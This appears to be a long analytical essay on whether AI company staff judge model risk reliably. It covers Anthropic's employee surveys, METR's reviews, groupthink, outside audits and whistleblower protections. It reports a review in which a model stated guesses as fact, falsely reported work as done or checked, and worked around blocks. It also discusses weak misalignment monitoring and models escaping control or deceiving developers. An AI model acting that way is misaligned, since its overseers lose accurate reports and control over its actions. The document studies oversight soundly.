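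AI companies are closer to the market without limits, because a company with enough computing power can take over a rival's customers quickly. Unlike making chemical weapons, working at an AI company also doesn't break a clear norm. Both experiments therefore suggest that the excuse would be tempting in AI, though neither studied career choices. Participants also traded or decided anonymously and couldn't make binding agreements with one another, whereas researchers and companies can at least try to.

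Hearing the excuse may change what people do. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked 2,414 people in Germany to choose between pairs of products, such as a cheap flight and a more expensive train journey with lower emissions. Some read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. They made more selfish choices, especially about travel and clothing, and also thought selfish choices were more common. These results are preliminary, but if they hold up, a company that keeps telling its staff that a rival would build the technology anyway could make them more willing to build it, whether or not the claim is true.

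Onlookers may partly accept the excuse too. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) found in *If not me, then who?* that people give a craftsman less credit for building a ship if others could easily have replaced him. They tested only good outcomes, so their results don't show whether people would also blame an easily replaced engineer less for a disaster.

### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid condemning themselves for harm they help to cause. They may appeal to a worthy cause, use harmless-sounding names, or compare their actions with something worse. They may pass responsibility to their superiors or spread it across a group. They may also play down the damage, or blame or dehumanise the victims. People who say "someone else would do it" are spreading the responsibility, and those who say "someone worse would do it" are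 comparing themselves favourably with others.

Bandura's theory explains why these arguments are attractive, but it can't show that they are false. A doctor who stays at a badly run hospital because she believes her replacement would be worse may find that belief comforting and still be right. A better test of her reasoning is whether she has tried to find out who would replace her.

Interviews suggest that some AI developers reason in these ways. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), by David Widder and colleagues, draws on interviews with people involved in a free software project for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos. Their beliefs that the technology was neutral and would arrive anyway were central to how they saw their responsibilities. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), by Widder and Dawn Nafus, draws on interviews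 with 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often thought preventing harm was beyond their power or wasn't their responsibility, and some left it to whoever handled the software before or after them.

These engineers sound different from the researchers in the University College London survey. Most of those researchers held the creators of AI systems accountable, though they may have been thinking of people other than themselves. Nobody appears to have measured moral disengagement among staff at frontier companies, so we don't know whether it is more common there than among AI researchers elsewhere.

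### Rotblat's reason for leaving

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because of a version of the replacement argument, and he left when it stopped being true. He feared that Germany would otherwise be the only country with the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls his shock in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He stayed some months longer because, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat*, he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain.

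Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany, but they found other reasons to stay. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. According to Rotblat, most of the scientists had no scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

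The project tested its bomb less than seven months after Rotblat left, so the replacement argument was probably right that one physicist could do little to delay it. But leaving also freed him to move into medical physics and help found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss disarmament. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation in 1995. He didn't claim to be unusually principled, and forty years after leaving he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

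An AI researcher who joins a company to keep a worse one from winning can follow Rotblat's example by writing down, before she starts, what would show that her reason no longer holds. For instance, her employer might weaken its safeguards to match a rival's, or the rival might adopt safeguards as good as her employer's. Without such a list, she could find a new reason to stay each time the old one no longer applies, as Rotblat's colleagues did.

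### Joining or refusing

People who join AI companies to work on safety usually have the strongest case for taking part. If they declined, the company might hire someone less able or leave the post empty. Some dangers are visible only in unreleased models, which outsiders can't study. If everyone who fears AI refuses to work at these companies, those who don't will make all the decisions there.

Even so, safety work can speed up the technology. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI safer, and it then helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. A safety researcher who applies the formula has to count that effect, along with any respectability she lends the company.

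A researcher can have reason to refuse even if her refusal wouldn't change the outcome. If she believes, as Coxon did, that private companies have no right to decide alone to take such a risk, the existence of a worse rival doesn't give her employer that right. She also has reason to distrust her own estimates of how careful she is, how careless her replacement would be and how little she speeds things up, because erring in her own favor on any of them lets her keep a very good salary.

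Refusing to work on a dangerous system has the most effect when researchers do it together. A frontier company could replace one researcher in a few weeks, but it would struggle to replace two hundred of its best. Staff could therefore promise to stop work on such a system if enough of their colleagues made the same promise. None of them would have to give up a career without affecting the project, and the company could no longer count on someone else to do the work.

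## How far can a company trust its own staff's judgement of risk?

A company can usually trust its staff to notice that something is wrong, and perhaps to judge which of two models is more dangerous. It has less reason to trust their conclusion that a risk is low, because that conclusion lets their work continue and is very hard to check. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published long accounts of how it reaches such conclusions and has let outsiders criticise them.

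### Where judgement comes in

Frontier AI companies publish rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to use or sell. The company tests the model, and if the results cross a threshold, it adds safeguards or holds the model back. Staff have to use their judgement at every step, even though the rules look mechanical.

A company's own staff choose the thresholds for judging risk. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists recent changes to this threshold and to the one for new biological and chemical weapons.

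Staff then have to interpret conflicting test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the company's account of the new model's abilities and risks, describes an exercise in which teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against a crop disease. Teams of generalists did better than teams with specialists in plant disease, which suggested that the model could stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons, because it produced few original ideas and showed poor strategic judgement, but said the decision was much less clear than for earlier models. Three months later, two chemistry experts rated the next version's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero.

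Writing the risk report takes more judgement. The August report bases its overall rating on a chain of claims, for example that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely" and that harm from certain other kinds of misalignment is "likely to be mitigated". Staff choose each of these likelihood grades.

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, had judged that Claude Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers. The officer relied on conversations with employees and on watching their work. Anthropic thought the judgement was well informed but admitted that its basis was hard to show to anyone else. The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 5* that the company's autonomy tests no longer distinguish between models and that Anthropic is "going on vibes".

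### Asking the staff

For a while, Anthropic also ran surveys. By early 2026 its models had passed most of the tests meant to show that they couldn't do a researcher's job, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how this worked. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

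The crucial question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 participants gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no".

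METR had other complaints about the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. The company told staff at the start that it would use the survey to rule a higher danger level in or out, and a heading above the main question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

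Following up only the worrying answers is a problem even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose four of the 16 really think the model is close to replacing a junior researcher, but three of them misread the question and answer "unlikely", while four of the other 12 misread it the other way and answer "likely". If the company talks only to the five who answered "likely", it corrects the four mistaken answers among them but misses the other three, and so counts one worried employee instead of four. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

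METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied substantially on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR's own tests had shown the model's limits, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence.

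The Mythos Preview system card appears to be the latest to give survey figures. Anthropic asked 18 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. If the other 13 all put the chance below 50%, the average answer could be anything from 17% to 53%.

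This time Anthropic published the answers without following them up. It wrote that it suspected the numbers would have fallen after follow-up, as they did before, and called the survey consistent with the model not being a replacement. Publishing the raw answers was an improvement, since readers can see that more than a quarter of those asked thought the model was already a replacement or might soon be one. Discounting those answers based on follow-up that Anthropic didn't do is harder to defend. A company that expects its staff to give more reassuring answers after follow-up can test this by asking all of them again.

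The June and September cards rely mainly on staff's experience of using the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, calls this the "most significant factor" in deciding that the model can't replace researchers. In June the company also examined 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5. In 41 of them the model stated a guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't, and in nine it worked around a block when it should have stopped. These examples are better evidence than a poll of staff, because other people can dispute what they mean. However, Anthropic used Claude to search for the mistakes, and a list of them is of little use until someone counts human engineers' mistakes in the same way.

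A model could also be dangerous without replacing anybody. METR points out that if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Staff could then truthfully report that the model can't do their jobs, so a company that asked them only about that would miss the danger.

### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

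METR doubted the survey partly because of its own research. In a trial it ran in the first half of 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each task. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Since those developers probably gain the most from it, the results are likely to understate the benefit. METR (2026) nevertheless concluded that recent models speed programmers up materially, though nobody knows by how much. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns that METR does not stand behind a widely quoted 18% gain from the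 new experiment. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR calling its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

The mistake these people made about their own work is still relevant. They were skilled, they judged the work soon after doing it, and they had no obvious reason to deceive anyone, yet most of them would have had the direction of the effect wrong. Respondents to the Anthropic survey had a harder task, which was to forecast what a model could do after three months of improvements.

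Programmers who overrate AI's help would probably also overrate its ability to do research, and so overstate the danger that ability poses. If Anthropic's staff share the habit, their answers may overstate the risk, contrary to what critics of AI companies might expect. But the survey's framing pushed answers towards understating it, and the company can't tell from the answers alone which effect was larger.

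People may be better at making comparisons than at judging absolute amounts. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, re-analysed the experiment's data and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time across all tasks, but 12% on those where developers had predicted a substantial saving. If that holds up, the developers had some idea where AI would help, even though they couldn't say how much. A company might therefore learn more by asking staff whether a new model is closer to doing their job than the last one, and on which tasks.

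### What METR found in the August report

Anthropic concluded in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that conclusion for METR in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

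Readers of the internal version of the report saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the safeguards too much.

The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself. The argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe applies only until Anthropic builds a stronger one, which it is trying to do. An argument based on safeguards could have been reused for the next model. Because this one depends on the model being weak, the company's rating could stay at "low" for several models and then suddenly become wrong.

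The company used to rate this risk "very low", but raised the rating after incidents in cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its automatic filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The staff who made the original assessment may have reasoned well from a mistaken belief about the filters.

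In November METR published a second assessment, based on far more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The evidence behind that judgement is mostly secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

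### How denial spreads

Individual mistakes tend to cancel out when a company asks enough people, unless everyone makes the same one. The economist Roland Bénabou explains in *Groupthink* (2013) how a whole organisation can come to ignore bad news even though each member would prefer to work somewhere that faced it.

In his model, people dread losses they expect, and they can avoid the dread by ignoring the warning signs. But then they carry on with a project they ought to stop. Whether denial spreads depends on how one person's denial affects the others. If colleagues who ignore the truth make things worse for you, the truth becomes more frightening, and you have more reason to ignore it too.

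Suppose ten engineers learn that their project is harmful. Each one who keeps working will eventually cost every member of the team $1,000, including herself. An engineer who accepts the news stops working, but until the losses arrive she feels dread as bad as losing half of what she expects her colleagues to cost her. An engineer who denies the news keeps working and feels no dread.

| Other engineers in denial | Cost of accepting the truth | Cost of denying it |
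|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 9 | $13,500 | $10,000 |

An engineer does best to face the truth if nobody else is in denial, but to join in the denial if everyone else is. The same ten people could therefore end up all facing the truth and losing nothing, or all in denial and losing $10,000 each. Once they are all in denial, nobody gains by being the first to face the truth, and about eight of them would have to do so together.

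When you benefit from your colleagues' persistence, their denial of bad news makes you less likely to deny it yourself. If the project is merely less profitable than everyone hoped, and their hard work still earns you some money, their optimism makes the truth easier to bear.

A frontier company fits the dangerous case if its work threatens everyone. An engineer worried about a falling share price can sell her shares, but resigning wouldn't protect her from an AI catastrophe, so what her former colleagues do would still frighten her. But staff at these companies talk about catastrophe constantly, so they are unlikely to deny the risk altogether. It would be easier to deny a narrower problem, such as flaws in the monitoring, and a team might prefer not to dwell on METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring.

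The model is theoretical, and nobody has tested it on an AI company. It shares a weakness with Akerlof and Dickens's model of dangerous jobs, since both assume that people have a good deal of freedom to choose their beliefs. Staff can also be unanimous for reasons other than dread, as when ten engineers agree because they have read the same reassuring test report.

### Remedies inside the company

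The first remedy is to have someone other than the builders assess the model. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they recognised and wrote off more bad loans when senior managers had left. Newcomers had no need to defend loans they hadn't made. Expecting a successor can be enough to make an assessor more candid. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) studied a bank that regularly moved its loan officers to new borrowers. Officers who expected to hand over a borrower in the near future wrote more accurate reports, with more bad news in them.

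Anthropic (2025) has tried something similar. An internal team whose job is to find flaws in its safety arguments reviewed a pilot risk report, as did METR. But internal reviewers still work for the same company as the people whose work they review, and often hold the same kind of shares. A safety team that must also help the company meet its launch dates would be in much the same position as NASA's managers before the Challenger disaster. The example of the loan officers suggests that a company could easily add one more check by telling each team of assessors that a different team will assess the same model again in six months.

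Asking for anonymous estimates before any discussion takes almost no effort. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as what Switzerland's population density is. When the students could see one another's answers, their answers converged and they became more confident but not more accurate. The usual way to keep some of the benefits of discussion is the Delphi method, in which people give estimates anonymously, see a summary and revise. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright found that it did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two.

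METR recommends that the staff survey use neutral wording and a larger sample, and that it either let respondents enter any percentage or offer an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". Anthropic could also ask all respondents anonymous follow-up questions. These changes wouldn't correct for flawed evidence that all the respondents had seen, but they would at least show whether respondents interpreted it the same way.

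Experiments also support recording dissent. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision. Each member held different facts, and the group could find the best candidate only by pooling them. Groups that initially agreed on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed found the best candidate more often, even when every member had started out wrong. So a dissenter can help a group even when she is wrong, because she makes the others share what they know.

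Readers of the Mythos Preview card learn that one person in 18 thought the model could already replace a junior colleague, but not why. That person may have misread the question, or may have used the model more than anyone else. A risk report could therefore print the strongest internal objection with the objector's reasons. Companies have to promise this in advance because, in Bénabou's model, an organisation gains from protecting dissenters before bad news arrives, but once its members are in denial they would rather silence the person who brings it up.

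The most direct way to find out whose judgement deserves trust is to score people's forecasts afterwards. The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose Ada and Ben each forecast 20 possible safety failures over a year, and five of them happen. If Ada gave every failure a 5% chance and Ben gave every one 25%, Ada scores 0.23 and Ben scores 0.19. Ada's forecast was still closer than Ben's for the 15 failures that didn't happen, so companies need to score many forecasts before deciding whose judgement is better.

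In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied markets in which staff at Google, Ford and a third firm bet on questions about their own business. The markets' forecasts had up to 25% less squared error than the firms' experts' forecasts, so ordinary employees can know things that official forecasts leave out. But Google's market was too optimistic, and a company that asked only its own staff might reproduce the bias it wanted to remove.

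Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but companies could score forecasts of smaller events that would show whether their safeguards work. For example, staff could forecast whether a model will break out of its test environment in the next six months, or whether they will discover that a filter has been failing for more than a month. If Anthropic's assessors had answered the second question every quarter, the eleven-month gap would have lowered the scores of those who were sure that such a failure couldn't happen.

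### When admitting a conflict makes things worse

A company might instead just tell readers that the people who wrote its risk report own shares in it. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed. In the experiment, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, and advisers who could look more closely sent them suggestions. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did.

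The guessers discounted the advice once they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their guesses became less accurate and they earned less, while the advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and also feel freer to do so because the other person has been warned.

The experiment involved strangers who would never meet again, whereas a company that publishes risk reports every few months has a reputation to lose. Its staff may also avoid conflicts of interest if they know they must disclose them. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts tended to avoid them when they could. But a researcher at a frontier company can hardly avoid owning shares if they are part of her pay. Disclosure would work better if staff could choose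 to avoid the conflict, for example if the people who sign the risk report could take cash instead of shares.

### Bringing in outside auditors

Governments have begun to ask for outside auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies are to choose their auditors a month before the standards have to exist. The deadlines carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes as voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.)

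An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any American state to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028.

The value of these audits will depend on who picks and pays the auditors. Experiments have shown that auditors unintentionally come to favour their clients. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have their pollution audited, and they normally hired their own auditors. These auditors often reported levels just under the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone repeat some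 of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

Most of the reforms to pollution audits would also apply to AI audits, although an AI auditor can't simply take a reading from a chimney. A state could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the companies, and a second team could repeat part of each audit. Under the White House deadlines, companies hire their own auditors.

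Companies can reply, with good reason, that outsiders don't know enough to judge. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model for ten business days, and its assessment rested mainly on benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and an interview that Anthropic provided. An evaluator in that position depends indirectly on insiders' judgement. The October review, which METR itself calls relatively lightweight, used only Anthropic's own report.

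More access reduces the problem but makes the evaluator more dependent on the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, because a bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges gives it credit for disclosing this, but Cain and colleagues' experiment with jars of coins is a reminder that disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it.

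METR's record so far is mixed evidence of its independence. It has publicly told Anthropic that a survey was badly designed, that a report was far from adequate and that a threshold may already have been crossed, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic could have vetoed the spring and October reviews, and METR ultimately agreed in all three of its reviews that the risk was low. It may have agreed because the risk was low or because it was too polite, and readers can't tell which because they haven't seen the evidence.

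Working with several companies at once should make an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, and a company that later refused to take part would stand out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could say that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had hidden nothing important to its conclusions.

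A legal right of access would help an outside auditor more than access that depends on the company's goodwill, but the auditor would still have to know what to ask for. The people who ran Anthropic's filters missed an eleven-month gap in them. An auditor with a checklist would probably have missed it too, unless an employee had suspected a problem and mentioned it.

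## When do employees who see a danger report it?

Employees report a danger only if they notice it, judge it serious, think it is their responsibility to raise it and believe they can do so safely. Whistleblowing means reporting a danger or wrong in one's own organisation to someone inside or outside it who can act. Most whistleblowing laws and company policies try to make reporting safe, but they do little about employees who have persuaded themselves that the problem is minor.

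### Four steps to a report

Suppose a safety filter at an AI company stops working, and 100 employees are in a position to notice. Forty notice, and 30% of those judge the problem serious. Of that group, 25% think it is up to them to raise it, and half of those believe they can do so safely. The expected number of reports is 1.5 (100 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.5).

Perfect protection from retaliation would double the average number of people who report, to 3. If twice as many people also judged the problem serious, the average would double again, to 6. But one good report may be enough, so the chance that nobody reports matters more than the average. That chance depends on whether people decide independently.

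| | Expected reports | Chance of silence if people judge separately | Chance of silence if everyone judges alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 1.5 | 22% | 70% |
| Perfect protection | 3 | 5% | 70% |
| Perfect protection, and twice the chance of judging it serious | 6 | 0.2% | 40% |

(In the last column, either everyone who notices thinks the problem serious or nobody does. The chance that they all do is 30% in the first two rows and 60% in the third.)

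If a team decides together that the failure is harmless, nobody on it sees anything to report, so even perfect protection makes almost no difference. Real teams fall somewhere between the two columns, but colleagues who hold the same shares, want the same launch date and have read the same reassuring test results are unlikely to judge independently. Motivated reasoning can therefore keep employees from using a reporting channel even when the law has made it safe.

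### Evidence on each step

Employees are well placed to notice wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. But the study could include only frauds that came out. The same economists later estimated that about two thirds of corporate fraud goes undetected, and in many of those cases some employees presumably suspected something.

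People often judge how serious a problem is by watching one another. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When two other people in the room, who were working for the experimenters, ignored the smoke, only 10% did. Those who stayed silent had usually decided that the smoke was steam or something from the air conditioning rather than a sign of fire.

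Darley and Latané also tested whether people think a problem is theirs to raise. Students talking over an intercom heard another student apparently have a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Later research found that the presence of others made less difference when the emergency was clearly dangerous. A broken filter or an odd test result is ambiguous, so AI staff who notice one are probably more like the students watching the smoke. They also have a reason to leave the problem to others, because most frontier companies have a safety team whose job it seems to be.

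Even a safe and simple channel may attract few reports. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To Defy or Not to Defy*, asked 149 students in Amsterdam to write a message recruiting friends for an experiment that the students had good reason to think was harmful. They could report it anonymously to an ethics committee by putting a form in a box. Only 9% did, while 77% wrote the message. When the situation was described to 138 other students, 65% predicted that they would report it. None of the students had a job to lose, so fear of dismissal can't explain the gap. Surveys that ask AI employees what they would do may also overstate how many would report a danger.

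Employees still have reason to fear retaliation. In 82% of the fraud cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties. Legal protection may encourage people to speak without making it much safer. Congress strengthened protection for US federal employees in 1989. In surveys of these employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, the share of witnesses to wrongdoing who reported it rose from about 30% in 1983 to 50% in 1992, but the share of those reporting who described reprisals or threats also rose, from 24% to 37%.

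Many people stay silent because they expect nothing to be done if they report a problem. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, who have studied whistleblowing since the early 1980s, worked with two colleagues to survey staff at a large American military base. In *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* (2004), they report that this expectation was the main reason people gave for not reporting. Staff who saw safety problems were also less likely to report them than staff who saw mismanagement or sexual harassment. The engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger the night before it broke apart had taken all four steps, and their managers overruled them.

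Money does seem to encourage reporting. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of what it recovers, and much of this fraud is in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample, compared with 14% of frauds in other industries. This would be hard to copy for AI, because a danger that breaks no law produces no fine to share.

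### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

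In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of frontier AI companies published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff contact the board, regulators and independent experts anonymously, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them much, because those laws cover illegal acts and many of the dangers they feared didn't involve breaking the law.

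Companies have since met some of these demands. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it used such clauses only where both sides promised not to criticise each other, and that its confidentiality terms didn't restrict reports to regulators. By contrast, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta policy director who wrote a critical memoir, faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaks her agreement not to disparage the company.

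### What companies' policies provide

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores whistleblowing policies on 29 points. The table shows a few of those points for the five American companies.

| Score out of 10 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the whole policy | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Investigators can write back to an anonymous reporter | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
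| Separate channel for complaints about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the media as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidentiality agreements can't block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting breaches of the safety framework | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The company measures whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Mistral and the three Chinese companies in the index averaged 0.5 or less.)

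A zero can mean that the Institute found no information, and some of the high scores rest on what companies wrote about themselves, which can be inconsistent. In its 2025 answers, OpenAI chose the option that its policy fully protected disclosure to outsiders, including accredited journalists, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies that enforce laws.

The policies have improved. In 2025 Anthropic still kept its policy private, and OpenAI had no deadlines for dealing with reports. By summer 2026 Anthropic had published its policy, and OpenAI had promised to acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. OpenAI's new version is dated 12 January 2026, less than two weeks after California's law on the subject took effect, so the law probably influenced it.

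Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of whether frontier staff know about these channels or trust them. The Institute's standard of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its record for the nine companies lists no such survey. A company that ran one should also ask who staff think is responsible for raising a problem, since 70% could feel safe raising one while nearly all of them left that to somebody else.

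Staff probably learn more from how a company treats their colleagues than from its policy. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking clear rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety concerns. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He added that talking to METR was his job. The three feared that the firings had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely.

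In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the case as evidence that companies can't oversee themselves. He and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral either. They say Wang opened an executive's email by accident and reported the mistake within minutes. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders and most of its remaining staff can't tell whether it punished Wang for carelessness or for candour. A researcher there who is unsure may decide to say less to the next evaluator.

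### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, extended the state's whistleblower protections to some AI employees who report a danger that breaks no law. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone, or deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

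LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the law's definition of a protected employee unclear. It could cover anyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. A data engineer who happens to discover a broken filter might therefore be unprotected, even if no one else has noticed it. The definition also excludes contractors, although frontier companies often hire them to test models.

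A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading human control. Harm from a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count.

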